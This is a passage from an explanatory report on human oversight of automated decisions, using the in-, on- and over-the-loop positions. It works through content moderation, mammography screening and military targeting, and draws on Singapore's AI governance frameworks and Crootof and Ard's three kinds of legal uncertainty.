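# Human oversight of automated decisions in content moderation, medicine and warfare: in the loop, on the loop and over the loop

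## Where a person can stand in an automated decision

Human oversight of automated decisions is the practice of giving a person some power over what a machine decides or proposes. The machine may follow a simple rule, such as blocking any message that contains a certain link, or use a model trained on millions of examples. In some arrangements, nothing happens until the person agrees. In others, the machine acts and the person can only stop it. In still others, the person writes the rules beforehand and checks the results later. Engineers, soldiers and lawyers describe these arrangements by where the person stands relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts.

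Social media companies, hospitals and armed forces all use such arrangements, and one example from each will recur:

- A user uploads a photograph of a wounded civilian to a social network. A classifier, meaning software that sorts content into categories, scores it as forbidden gore, and the platform takes it down within seconds. The user can appeal to a human moderator.
- A woman has a routine mammogram. Software marks a suspicious area on the images, and a radiologist looks at the images and the mark and decides whether to call her back for more tests.
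- An army's software combines drone footage with intercepted phone data and lists a building as a probable enemy command post. An officer approves or rejects the proposal, and a crew carries out the strike.

### Steps and positions

Each example follows the same steps. The system takes an input and computes a score or a recommendation. A person or a machine turns that into a decision, an action follows, and later there may be a correction.

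The classifier's score is separate from the decision to act on it. Suppose the classifier gives the photograph a 93 percent chance of breaking the rule on gore. The post comes down because an employee chose, perhaps months earlier, to have the system remove anything above 90 percent. The radiologist decides how to act on the score separately for each patient.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work in nearly this way, into four functions ranging from acquiring and analysing information to selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. The army's software gathers and analyses information with little human help, while people still choose the target and fire. Later correction is not one of the four functions, but it needs its own step here because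 a platform can restore a post, whereas an army cannot undo a strike.

Four positions follow from these steps, and from here on the terms have the meanings in this table.

| Position | What the person can do | Where in the sequence | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approve, change or reject each decision | Between the recommendation and the action | The action does not happen |
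| On the loop | Watch the system work and stop or override it | Alongside the decision and the action | The action goes ahead |
| Over the loop | Set rules and thresholds, audit results, suspend the system | Before the input and after the action | All actions go ahead until someone changes or suspends the system |
| Out of the loop (some authors write "off the loop") | Nothing | Nowhere | The action goes ahead |

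"In the loop" and "on the loop" differ mostly in what happens when the person does not respond: the first kind of system waits, and the second carries on. Cases queue when a radiologist falls behind, but an automatic gun keeps firing when the operator watching it falls behind.

One system can have people in several positions. The policy team that chose the 90 percent threshold is over the loop. No one was in the loop when the platform removed the photograph, but the moderator who hears the appeal is in the loop for a second decision, whether to restore it. To the user, having someone over the loop can feel much like having no one at all, since no person looked at the photograph before the platform removed it. The policy team makes a difference across many posts, when it notices that the platform keeps removing war reporting and raises the threshold.

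### Where the words come from

The practice of grading human control draws heavily on supervisory control, a branch of engineering in which a person instructs a computer, lets it run a device for short periods, and watches, ready to take over or reprogram it. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) applied it to remotely operated vehicles that search for and handle objects under water. Sharing some control between person and computer was the practical choice because divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, murky water and signal delays made direct remote control clumsy, and nobody could yet build a robot able to work there alone.

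Sheridan and Verplank describe ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer lists options, at level 3 it suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the person may or may not take. At level 5 the computer carries out the action if the person approves. At level 6 it tells the person before acting, in time for the person to stop it. From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ in whether it tells the person afterwards. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all. In today's terms, the line between "in the loop" and "on the loop" falls between levels 5 and 6.

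Levels of automation grade how much of the work the machine does, which does not determine the person's position in the decision. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn against confusing the two in *Humans in the Loop*, using cars as an example. The Society of Automotive Engineers reserves its top level for a vehicle that can drive itself in all conditions. Such a car may still have a steering wheel, and liability law may give a passenger good reason to use it.

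The terms spread through military writing. The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) predicted that people would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, used the same wording to classify robotic weapons. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, an on-the-loop weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. Two military lawyers, Schmitt and Thurnher, replied in *Out of the Loop* and credited *Losing Humanity* with starting the legal debate over removing people from the decision.

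The US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons on 21 November 2012. Human Rights Watch (2013) described it as the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons, and read it as keeping a human in the loop for lethal force, at least for the time being. The two organisations used different terms. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched its own "on-the-loop" weapon to the directive's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". The directive's broader term, "autonomous weapon system", covered weapons both with and without a supervisor. A statement about "autonomous weapons" could therefore include a gun with an operator beside it, if the speaker used the directive's definition.

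### Singapore's two frameworks

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) applied this vocabulary to ordinary business in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), voluntary guidance for companies in any sector. The first edition appeared in January 2019. The framework lists three positions. A doctor who gets diagnoses from software but makes the final choice is in the loop. When an online shop recommends products automatically, its people are out of the loop. The PDPC treats "over the loop (or on the loop)" as a single position, in which a person supervises the model, can take control when it fails and can adjust its parameters while it runs.

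PDPC's example of "over the loop" is a driver with satellite navigation, who can alter the route on the way. The example is awkward because the driver picks a route from several on offer, and PDPC elsewhere describes a recommendation that waits for a person's choice as "in the loop". The same document includes an illustration from Suade Labs, which makes software for financial regulation and uses the term differently. The company keeps a person in the loop to interpret results, and uses "over the loop" for tuning the model according to whether its customers would rather have false alarms or missed cases. Such tuning involves setting thresholds, which is quite different from watching a system and stepping in.

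To help companies choose a position, PDPC offers a matrix of four boxes that combine high or low probability of harm with high or low severity. The matrix's only worked example is an online grocer that wants to automate its food recommendations. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer still decides what to buy, so the grocer can leave people out of the loop whether mistakes are common or rare. PDPC gives no position for the high-severity boxes, where a wrong diagnosis would presumably go. It does advise that in safety-critical systems, a person should be able to take control with enough information to decide well, or the system should be able to shut down safely.

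The matrix is most useful for ordering the discussion. Its axes measure harm to one individual or organisation from a decision about them, so a very large number of small mistakes still counts as low severity. PDPC acknowledges elsewhere that some risks appear only across a group, and it names further factors to weigh: the kind of harm, whether it is reversible, whether the individual can obtain recourse, and whether human involvement is feasible. In high-speed finance, for instance, a person cannot feasibly approve each trade.

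Feasibility takes up more room in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA is the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the body that Singapore's data protection law also designates as the PDPC. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a database or a payment service. The first version, from January 2026, distinguishes four levels of human involvement:

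- The agent proposes and the human operates, directing and approving every step.
- The agent and the human collaborate. The agent needs approval at significant steps, and the human can pause it or take over at any time.
- The agent operates and the human approves, but only at critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or making a large payment.
- The agent operates and the human observes. No step needs approval, though someone may audit the actions afterwards.

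These levels do not match the older positions exactly. Collaboration mixes "in" with "on", because the person approves some steps and can interrupt the others. An observer is on the loop if they can halt the agent, and over it if they only read the logs later and can then change or suspend it. IMDA in effect asks where the person stands for each action rather than for the whole system. The same agent can search files unattended but wait for a person's approval before it sends an email, because sending is irreversible.

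IMDA asks companies to reserve human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, partly because it considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. It also asks them to audit the approvals, since people tend to over-trust a system that has usually been right. Singapore issued version 1.5 of the framework in May. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) describes it as expanding the guidance on human accountability and on risks from several agents working together.

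### Conflicting usage

These fields use different labels for the same person. Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made with an algorithm. They note that this includes the supervisor whom others would place on the loop. It also includes a person who rubber-stamps everything. They use this definition to study laws that put people into automated systems. Lawmakers often do not consider whether the person can do anything useful there.

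Human Rights Watch, by contrast, counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a person is nominally on the loop but their supervision is so limited that the weapon is effectively outside human control.

The operator of C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, can be labelled differently depending on the source and the definition. According to a US Army publication, a human operator certifies the target, which sounds like "in the loop". The military analyst Peter W. Singer describes an operator who has only a veto and half a second to use it, which is "on the loop". Under Crootof and colleagues' definition, the operator would be "in the loop" on either account. Human Rights Watch's test for nominal supervision points towards "out of the loop", although the organisation classes C-RAM as an automatic system and only a precursor of the weapons it wants to ban.

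"Over the loop" also has more than one meaning. Unlike the 2020 framework, Shepherdson (2026) separates it from "on the loop" in *‘Human-in-the-Loop’ Is Not a Magic Wand*, practical guidance from the head of a Singapore training firm. For Shepherdson, a person on the loop monitors a running system and can intervene, while people over the loop are committees, auditors and senior managers who decide whether the system should exist in its present form, and whether to restrict, pause or retire it.

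This report keeps that separation. For the people in a targeted building, someone who can stop the strike holds a very different power from someone who can only change the criteria for next month's strikes. The positions describe formal power, so an operator who has half a second to intervene is on the loop even if that is too little time to do any good.

It is harder to decide where the loop begins and ends, and choosing between "in", "on" and "over" does not settle this. Crootof and colleagues give the example of an elevator. If its task is to move to the requested floor, it has run without a human in the loop since the last elevator operators left, but if its task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. The grocer's recommendations are ambiguous in the same way, because no employee checks them but the customer approves every purchase. Where the loop is drawn matters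 more in warfare. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed defining autonomous weapons by their "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Crootof and colleagues object that this leaves out the people who build, train and use software that only recommends targets, even though a recommendation can lead to a death.

### The three cases side by side

PDPC's extra factors bring out how unlike the three examples are.

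| | Removed post | Mammogram | Proposed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | More posts than any staff could read | As many scans as radiologists can get through | A few planned strikes, or long lists that software generates |
| Time available | Seconds, if the aim is to stop the post spreading | Usually enough to look properly, and to ask a colleague | Days for a fixed building, moments for an incoming rocket |
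| Reversibility | The platform can restore the post, though its audience may have moved on | More tests can clear a false alarm; a missed cancer may grow | None for the dead |
| Complaint by the person harmed | An appeal, soon after removal | A complaint or lawsuit, if she learns of the mistake | None beforehand; survivors may struggle to find anyone who will hear them |

The volume of decisions limits where a person can stand. Roy Ka-Wei Lee and Brian Lim, in The Straits Times' *A ‘human in the loop’ isn’t enough* (2026), compare an employee who oversees 10 AI decisions a day with one who oversees 10,000. Both employers can claim human supervision, but only the first employee can really review the decisions. A platform that wanted a person in the loop for every post would have to delay publication or hire an impractical number of reviewers, so most of its human judgment has to go into the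 rules. A hospital can assign a radiologist to every mammogram because radiologists were already reading every one before the software arrived.

Whether a mistake can be reversed depends on whether it was a false alarm or a miss. A platform can restore a photograph that it wrongly removed, but it cannot take back a threat or an intimate image that it wrongly left up once thousands of people have copied it. Similarly, a false alarm on a mammogram means some anxious days and another test for the woman, while a missed tumour may lead to her death.

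Of the three fields, warfare has the widest range of decision speeds and the least reversible harm, but the harm from its fastest decisions is not always the hardest to reverse. C-RAM leaves its operator half a second and shoots at rockets, although Human Rights Watch points out that falling shrapnel can still kill civilians. An officer deciding whether to attack a fixed building may have much longer. Lack of time is therefore a better argument for automating defence against munitions than for automating attacks on people.

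The chance to complain matters both for fairness and because complaints are one of the ways an organisation learns that it was wrong. A user whose photograph is removed knows at once and has good reason to object. A woman whose tumour was missed may not find out until her next screening, or until she falls ill. If an army strikes a home that it mistook for a military target, the people best placed to report the error may have died in the strike, and the army may go on counting it as a success. When the people harmed cannot report a mistake, catching it depends far more on whoever reviews the decision before it takes effect.

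## Three kinds of legal uncertainty, and how moving the person changes them

Many of the rules that govern medicine, publishing and war developed when people made the decisions, so whoever wrote them could assume that a doctor would make the diagnosis or a commander would give the order. When a hospital or an army moves that person from approving each decision to watching a system, or to auditing it once a month, lawyers have to work out what the old rule now requires.

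Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, offer a general method for problems of this sort. Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard are American law professors, and their premise is that new technologies mostly revive familiar kinds of legal doubt. A lawyer who can name the kind of doubt can borrow from earlier episodes, even ones about railways or submarines. They distinguish three kinds:

- Application uncertainty is doubt about whether and how existing law applies.
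- Normative uncertainty is doubt about whether the law, as it applies, still serves its purpose. (Moral philosophers use the same phrase for doubt about which moral principles are right.)
- Institutional uncertainty is doubt about which body has the authority, competence and legitimacy to settle the other two.

Their example is a self-driving car on a highway. Lawmakers wrote speed limits for human drivers, so whether the limits bind a car without one is an application question. Even if they do, whether they should is a normative question, and the answer depends on what the limit is for. A limit that exists because people react too slowly at high speed may be pointless for a car that reacts faster, but one meant to save fuel or reduce pollution makes as much sense as before.

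Someone then has to choose between those readings. A court can extend the speed limit to the new car, but it has no general power to make law. A legislature has that power but lacks an agency's expertise. Even the American road safety agency has less expertise in robotics than in roads.

### Gaps, overlaps and purposes

Application uncertainty can be a gap, where it is unclear that any law applies, or an overlap, where several laws apply and may conflict. American federal gun law is an example of a gap. It regulates the sale and transfer of guns because few people used to make their own, but 3D printers have made that much easier. For overlaps, Crootof and Ard borrow a classroom example from another law professor, Kiel Brennan-Marquez, in which somebody invents the houseboat in a country that has one set of laws for houses and another for boats.

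The houseboat can also be treated as a gap if floating homes raise problems that lawmakers didn't foresee when writing either set of laws. Lawyers exploit this choice. People who call it an overlap usually argue for clarifying existing law, while those who call it a gap usually argue for new law. A company that calls its software "a tool the doctor uses" and a critic who calls it "an unlicensed doctor" are having the same kind of argument about classification.

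A defensible answer to an application question can still be a bad one. A group of experts studying how the law of war applies to cyber operations considered whether civilian data is a civilian "object", which armies may not attack. They decided that it is not, because nobody can see or touch it. On that reading, an army may destroy the records of everyone's bank accounts, even though it may not destroy a bank branch.

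The experts' reading leaves the law underinclusive, meaning that it doesn't cover all the conduct it must cover to achieve its aim. A law can also become overinclusive and restrict useful conduct for no good reason. American rules require commercial truck drivers to rest for at least ten hours a day, which would make little sense for a truck with no driver. New York law still requires a seat for the operator in public passenger elevators.

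Gaps and underinclusion do not always go together. Several consumer, cybersecurity and data protection laws may apply to a self-driving car and still leave its passengers with too little privacy.

Sometimes people change their minds about the purpose itself. As industrial machinery began to injure large numbers of people, American courts stopped holding defendants liable simply for causing an injury and started to require proof of carelessness, possibly to protect young industries. Critics of facial recognition now disagree in a similar way. Some want it to work equally well on every demographic group, while others object to the power it gives its users and would not be satisfied by a more accurate system.

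Crootof and Ard give institutional uncertainty the least space in the article because they leave most of it to a separate paper. Their main historical example is the regulation of American railways. Congress wanted to control shipping rates but had neither the economic expertise to set them nor the staff to monitor them. It considered leaving the matter to the courts but doubted that judges would be quick or expert enough, so in 1887 it created a specialised regulator. Too many regulators can cause as much trouble as too few. For example, more than ten American agencies arguably have a say over a modern tractor because it runs on software.

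Distinguishing the three kinds of uncertainty helps people notice when they are arguing about different questions. One lawyer asks whether Uber drivers are employees under current law, another asks whether treating them as employees would be fair, and each thinks the other is avoiding the question. The same thing happens in arguments about human oversight. If a patient asks whether a doctor's review did any good, the question is about the rule's purpose, and a hospital that replies "a doctor reviewed every scan" has answered a question about compliance instead.

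### Who has to press for change

Before choosing a remedy, lawmakers need to decide what to do while the facts are uncertain. Crootof and Ard describe a range of approaches. At the permissive end, lawmakers hold off until someone identifies a harm that is likely and serious enough. At the precautionary end, they restrict a technology first, with a ban, a moratorium or a requirement that its maker show it is safe. The US Food and Drug Administration takes the precautionary approach to new medicines. A regulator that does nothing while waiting for a full study of costs and benefits is taking the permissive approach.

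The choice also determines who must get a bad rule changed. Under a permissive approach, the people a technology harms have to persuade lawmakers to act. If they are numerous and each loses only a little, they will struggle to organise, while the few companies that profit will organise easily. Scientists recognised the dangers of leaded petrol in the 1920s, but the industry's lobbyists held off regulation for more than 50 years. Powerful victims find it easier to get lawmakers to act. About a year after the public first heard of deepfakes, which people expected to be used against politicians, Congress required intelligence officials to report foreign deepfakes aimed at American elections.

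A precautionary approach puts the burden of proof on the maker, who has the motive and the money to show that a safe product is safe. This helps correct the mistake of treating a safe product as dangerous. Neither approach is good at correcting the opposite mistake, in which regulators treat a dangerous product as safe. Precaution also harms people, such as patients who die while a useful cancer drug is still being tested.

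This reasoning favours different defaults in the three recurring examples, because the people harmed differ so much in their chance to complain. Even the user whose photograph disappears has little influence over a large platform. People near a building that a foreign army has wrongly listed as a command post have no vote or lobby in that army's country. The case for precaution is stronger when the people at risk can do less to correct a permissive rule, so by that test it is strongest in warfare.

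A legal requirement to keep a person in the loop is a precautionary rule if it lasts until the maker shows that the system works as well without that person. If the person adds nothing but delay, the requirement harms those who would have benefited from a faster decision, and they may never find out. Precautionary rules usually have this weakness.

### Old law, new law or a new regime

The last step is choosing a remedy. Lawyers can stretch existing law by analogy, or lawmakers can write new law or reassess the whole regime, including the institutions that run it. According to Crootof and Ard, lawyers overwhelmingly prefer analogy, which usually takes the fewest resources and lets people agree on a result without agreeing on the principle behind it.

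Applying existing rules to a new technology can go badly wrong. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 applied the rules for surface warships to submarines, including the duty to get a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine has no room for them and cannot safely escort the ship to port. Navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War, but it is technically still in force.

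An analogy for autonomous weapons can suit one legal question and fail on another. Lawyers can treat them like other weapons when deciding how an army may lawfully use them. The comparison fails when they ask who is responsible for a malfunction, because the machine acts independently and no threat of punishment will deter it. Crootof and Ard suggest that child soldiers and animals used in combat are closer analogies. But international criminal law holds neither liable, so even these analogies leave a gap, which Crootof has argued new law should fill.

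New laws that are worded broadly and name no particular technology last longer and are easier to agree on, but they leave the hard decisions to whoever interprets them. The demand for "meaningful human control" over weapons, roughly that a person should have enough information, time and power to govern the use of force, appeals to many states partly because they can read it so differently. Lyria Bennett Moses, another scholar of law and technology, doubts that careful drafting can solve this problem, because technology-neutral wording may work for existing technologies and still fail as they change. Bennett Moses therefore puts more weight on the institutions that keep the law up to date.

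### The comparison that Crootof and Ard propose

Crootof and Ard's article discusses content moderation, medicine and warfare in two sentences. They grant that having people in the loop obviously raises different concerns in each field, but say there is "much to be gained by considering the shared application, normative, and institutional uncertainties". A footnote cites *Humans in the Loop*, then an unpublished draft.

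The draft first chapter of Crootof and Ard's casebook *Technology Law* (2025) repeats the point with a small change, tying it to the question of which decisions in the three fields people should delegate to artificial intelligence. That question is wider because it includes whether to use a machine at all. Neither the article nor the draft chapter makes the comparison.

Michael Madison made a related complaint about a draft of the article in a 2021 review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. Madison admired the draft as a field guide but thought it was a tool for understanding problems rather than a working method for deciding them. Crootof and Ard had not applied the whole framework to any case, real or imaginary, and had put off comparing institutions.

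Crootof has since applied the method to cars that could drive themselves back to the lender after a missed payment. The usual legal analysis, as *Technology Law* recounts, would have asked only how repossession law protects public safety. Working through the other uncertainties revealed further interests that the old practice had protected without anyone writing them down, such as the borrower's chance to deal with a human being. The University of Richmond's *Technology and the law* (2026), which announced the finished coursebook in September, says the authors also apply the method to railways, smartphones and imaginary teleporters.

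In the repossession case, the repo agent was a human in the loop, though nobody had thought of the agent that way. An agent who finds a child asleep in the back seat will presumably leave the car alone. Lawmakers had no reason to require that judgment while a person carried out every repossession.

### An illustration: software that reads eye photographs

The clinic in this example and its country's laws are invented, but real devices do similar screening. Diabetes can damage the retina, at the back of the eye, before the patient notices it. The clinic photographs its patients' retinas, and software scores each photograph for signs of damage. Patients who score above a threshold get a referral to a specialist, and the rest are told they can come back in a year.

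Three laws matter: one allows only licensed doctors to diagnose disease, one lets patients sue if a doctor's carelessness harms them, and one requires a device regulator to approve any equipment that helps doctors diagnose.

The doctor starts in the loop. She looks at each photograph and its score, then signs the result. The laws apply much as they did before the clinic bought the software, and the courts, the medical board and the device regulator keep their usual jobs, so there is little application or institutional uncertainty. But there is already some normative uncertainty. If the doctor signs 400 results in a morning, the clinic obeys the licensing law, but its patients may not get the trained judgment the law was meant to secure.

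The clinic then moves her onto the loop, so the software sends each result after ten minutes unless she stops it. Application uncertainty grows sharply. Suppose a wrong result goes out while she is busy with another patient. The clinic's lawyer will say that she approved it by letting it through, and the patient's lawyer will say that no doctor diagnosed anything. A court may also have to decide whether she was careless to miss one wrong result among the forty on her screen.

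The normative doubt also grows, because a chance to step in protects the patient less than making the software wait for a signature. The ten-minute delay creates an institutional doubt. The device regulator sees it as a machine setting, while the medical board sees it as a standard of medical practice, so they may want different lengths.

Next, the clinic stops watching individual results and puts its doctors over the loop. A committee sets the threshold, checks 200 past photographs a month and can suspend the service. There is no longer any question of whether a silent doctor made a diagnosis, because no doctor has the chance to make one. The service now looks plainly illegal, so suppose the legislature amends the licensing law to allow results from approved software "under a doctor's supervision". The only application uncertainty left is whether a monthly check counts as supervision.

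Normative uncertainty now concerns patients as a group. If the committee raises the threshold, fewer healthy people make a needless trip to the specialist, but more people with early disease go home reassured. One of them may lose her sight and have no claim, because no doctor was careless with her photograph and the committee may have chosen sensibly for patients as a whole. The carelessness law would then be underinclusive, at least for anyone who thinks its purpose is to compensate injured patients. Institutional uncertainty grows too, because the committee knows the medicine but no one elected it to decide how many missed cases are acceptable in exchange for a shorter queue.

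Finally, the clinic disbands the committee and installs software that nobody can adjust, override or suspend, so everyone is out of the loop. If the law still requires supervision, the service is illegal and no application uncertainty remains. If the legislature drops that requirement, the licensing question also has a clear answer, but the carelessness law now has a gap, because it covers doctors and there is no doctor to sue.

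The normative question then resembles the one about speed limits. If the licensing law exists to make diagnoses accurate, and the software misses less disease than doctors do, then requiring a doctor is overinclusive, and people lose their sight where doctors are scarce. If the law also exists to give patients someone who can explain a result and answer for it, better accuracy does not settle the question. In practice, the device regulator may make much of this decision when it approves the software. It is qualified to test accuracy but has no obvious authority to decide whether patients are entitled to a doctor.

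So legal doubt does not necessarily grow steadily as the person steps back. In this example, application uncertainty is worst when the doctor is on the loop, present but perhaps doing nothing, and a clear ban or permission removes much of it once the doctor steps further back. Other laws would produce a different pattern. If the licensing law had required only that a doctor have the opportunity to review each result, the ten-minute window would have been an easy case.

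The lesson more likely to hold elsewhere seems to be that settling one doubt moves the difficulty to another place, as Crootof and Ard warn in general terms. By allowing supervised software, the legislature settled most of the application question but left the committee to choose which patients' disease would be missed. Few patients will challenge that choice, because those whom the software wrongly reassured will not know for some time, whereas the manufacturer will know exactly which rules restrict it.

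### The law of the horse

Some lawyers would object to the whole exercise. Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, made the classic objection at a 1996 conference on internet law, in an address that *Technology Law* excerpts at length. He recalled that Gerhard Casper, a former dean of the University of Chicago's law school, had been proud that the school offered no course in "the law of the horse". Many court cases involve people selling horses, racing them or getting kicked by them, but a student who read them all would still understand contracts and injuries poorly, because the unifying principles lie in the general law of contract and tort. Easterbrook thought the law of cyberspace would be just as shallow, and added that lawyers' beliefs about computers were likely to be false.

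A "law of the human in the loop" is open to the same criticism. A radiologist's review falls under medical negligence law, a moderator's under the law of speech and contract, and a targeting officer's under the law of armed conflict. An expert in any of these fields may reasonably doubt that they can learn much from the other two.

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied to Easterbrook that cyberspace shows something about law in general, that it is only one way to control behaviour. Nobody needs a law against stealing skyscrapers, because they are too big and heavy to steal. Software design also restrains what people can do online, so whoever writes the software is regulating them. Design can limit human oversight too. An engineer who gives an operator only half a second to stop a gun reduces human control by more than most legal rules could restore.

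*Technology Law* takes a middle position, agreeing with Easterbrook that not every new device needs its own body of law, and with Lessig that studying one technology can show how law works more broadly. It proposes studying the relationship between law and technology in general, arguing that specialists who stay within one subject keep starting from scratch.

Easterbrook objected to studying only one kind of animal, and advised mixing cases about horses with others about "cucumbers, cats, coal, and cribs". Comparing a moderator, a radiologist and an officer follows that advice. If a principle about human review holds for all three, it is a better candidate for a general rule than anything a lawyer could learn from hospitals alone. Easterbrook is still right about the details, because a court cannot learn from a comparison with warfare how carefully a radiologist must look at a scan.

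### Exceptional technologies, killing and healing

In a 2015 article, Ryan Calo, another law professor, drew on internet law to think about robots because he saw robotics, like the internet, as an exceptional technology whose special features explained its effect on the law. Crootof and Ard credit Calo with inspiring their own attempt to apply lessons from one technology to another, but they disagree that only exceptional technologies deserve such treatment.

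*Technology Law* replies that easy cases are informative too. Last year's speed limits clearly apply to this year's Honda Civic, partly because safety standards, product liability and traffic enforcement already form a stable background. That background is easy to overlook if one studies only the technologies that cause trouble. *Technology Law* also treats the relevant features of a technology as depending on the legal question. Having four wheels matters to a rule about axles but not to a speed limit.

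In *Law and Technology*, Calo (2026) proposes his own step-by-step method and argues that law and technology deserves to be a field. The book's summary lists special difficulties that technology creates for law, including that it obscures human will and responsibility. A doctor with ten minutes to stop a result illustrates this last difficulty well.

Whether robots or AI systems are exceptional matters little for human oversight. A crude link-blocking filter can leave its supervisor as idle as an advanced model would. Speed and volume matter, but simple machines can be very fast.

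A more serious worry is that comparing these jobs hides what is special about killing or healing. A doctor acts for the patient, normally with the patient's consent, while a soldier may set out to kill someone who has agreed to nothing, and a moderator does neither. Describing all three as reviewers who catch errors can suggest that the only objection to a machine that kills is that it sometimes kills the wrong person. Many people think a machine should not decide to kill even if it never errs.

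The comparison can accommodate this objection if the purpose of oversight is treated as a separate question. Someone who thinks the officer is there so that a human being takes moral responsibility for every death need not take the same view of whoever checks eye photographs. The fields can safely share questions, and findings about how people behave when they watch a screen for hours. Rules are harder to transfer, as the submarine treaties showed. "Let the software decide once it is more accurate than people" may be sensible for retinas, but anyone applying it to targets would first have to show that accuracy was the only reason for having an officer.

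The vocabulary still carries some risk. "False positive" can refer to a second appointment in medicine or the death of a family in war, and using the term for both can make the deaths sound as minor as the appointment. Writers can avoid this by consistently stating what happened and to whom.

### Five shared questions

For a person overseeing a machine, the three kinds of uncertainty lead to five questions that arise in every sector.

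- What is the person for? A radiologist may be there to catch errors, a moderator to hear the user's side, and an officer to take responsibility for a death. Until someone settles this, nobody can say whether a rule that requires a person is achieving its purpose.
- Can the person do it? This is a matter of evidence, and the answer may differ between a doctor with one photograph and the same doctor with 400.
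- Does the law count what the person does as human review? This is application uncertainty, as when the clinic's doctor let a result go out without looking at it.
- Who answers when the decision is wrong? A signature points to the person who signed. With a threshold that a committee set last year, or software that nobody can adjust, existing law may point to several people or to no one.
- Who decides where the person stands? A platform's managers, a device regulator and a defence ministry can each move the person with a change to a setting or a rule. The people who live with the results may dispute their authority, their competence or their legitimacy.

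## What the person is there to do

A radiologist who checks a mammogram after software has marked it may be there to catch the software's mistakes, to explain the result to the patient, or to be the person the patient can sue. A hospital that wants her to catch mistakes has to give her time and good images, but it only needs her name on the form if she is there just to take legal responsibility.

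Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers rarely say which of these they have in mind. The three law professors disagree about much else and take no joint position on which decisions a machine should make. Nicholson Price expects AI to do tremendous good in medicine, while Rebecca Crootof expects autonomous weapons to make horrific mistakes. All three argue that lawmakers who want a person in the loop should state the person's job, then regulate the whole system so that the person can do it.

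### How the law already moves people in and out

Law affects whether a person is in the loop in four ways, often by accident:

- It can require a person. When a government agency in Colorado uses facial recognition for a decision with legal effects, a trained person with authority to change the decision must review it. Other requirements are older than the technology. Road treaties of 1949 and 1968 require every vehicle to have a driver able to control it, which may now oblige a self-driving car to carry one.
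- It can encourage one. Under an American statute of 2016, software that advises a health professional usually escapes approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if the professional can review the basis for the advice. Duke University's team worked with officials to make sure that its warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, qualified.
- It can discourage one. YouTube reportedly automates copyright takedowns partly because a human reviewer would have to think harder about fair use, the American exception for purposes such as criticism.
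- It can prohibit one. In 2023 Crootof and colleagues knew of no outright ban. The nearest relatives they found were sentencing laws that once left American judges little discretion, and tables that fix the compensation for each workplace injury.

The lack of a legal requirement can also keep people out of a decision. Computers trade shares in millionths of a second, and since no law requires a person to approve each trade, no firm that wants to compete will employ someone to do it.

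The FDA exemption is an incentive that can fail to produce the review it is meant to encourage. It depends on the developer intending a professional to review the software's advice, and a busy doctor may not review it. Software can then avoid the regulator's check without anyone else checking it carefully.

### The MABA-MABA trap

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, who was studying air traffic control, listed what people do better and what machines do better. He judged machines better at routine work and people better at improvising. Such lists later became known as "MABA-MABA", from "men are better at, machines are better at". Crootof and colleagues use "MABA-MABA trap" for the mistaken belief that adding a person to a machine yields the strengths of both and no new problems.

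Giving people the tasks they do better than software can be a trap, because automating the other tasks can remove the attention that made people better. Software steers well round a motorway bend but may not handle strange debris in the road correctly, and people cope better with surprises. Suppose a regulator therefore tells the manufacturer to give the driver control whenever the car can't identify something. People cope better with surprises on the road when they have been watching it, but this driver has had nothing to do for an hour and has probably looked away. She now has to notice the alarm, find the debris and steer, all at once.

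American road safety investigators found sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 30 metres in a second. Crootof and colleagues suspect that Tesla may have intended this timing, since its chief executive, Elon Musk, has often pointed out that Autopilot was off at the moment of a collision. The timing doesn't prove intent, because software that switches off in situations it can't handle will tend to do so just before a crash. Either way, the drivers had too little time to do anything useful. A better design would warn the driver early enough to assess the situation or, when there is no time for that, keep the machine in control.

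Other failures came from how people and machines worked together. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, staff let the water fall below the top of the reactor core after an instrument showed an open valve as closed. No instrument showed whether water still covered the core. In 2017 the captain of the destroyer USS John McCain, who distrusted its faulty navigation system, ran the system in manual mode without knowing that this switched off safeguards. The crew lost track of which station was steering, and ten sailors died in the collision that followed.

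The case of the McCain's captain suggests that teaching people to distrust machines will not solve the problem. Distrust is sometimes right, as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. But a general habit of suspicion does not help operators recognize when distrust is warranted.

Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, found a similar pattern across five areas of law, from railway safety to automated phone calls. Lawmakers tried to protect something they valued by simply putting a person into the loop or taking one out, and protected it less well as a result. Jones also describes a combination of people and machines that worked. In a 2005 online chess tournament, two American amateurs using computers beat both a chess supercomputer and teams of grandmasters. The amateurs were much weaker players than the grandmasters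 but much better at working with their machines.

### Nine roles

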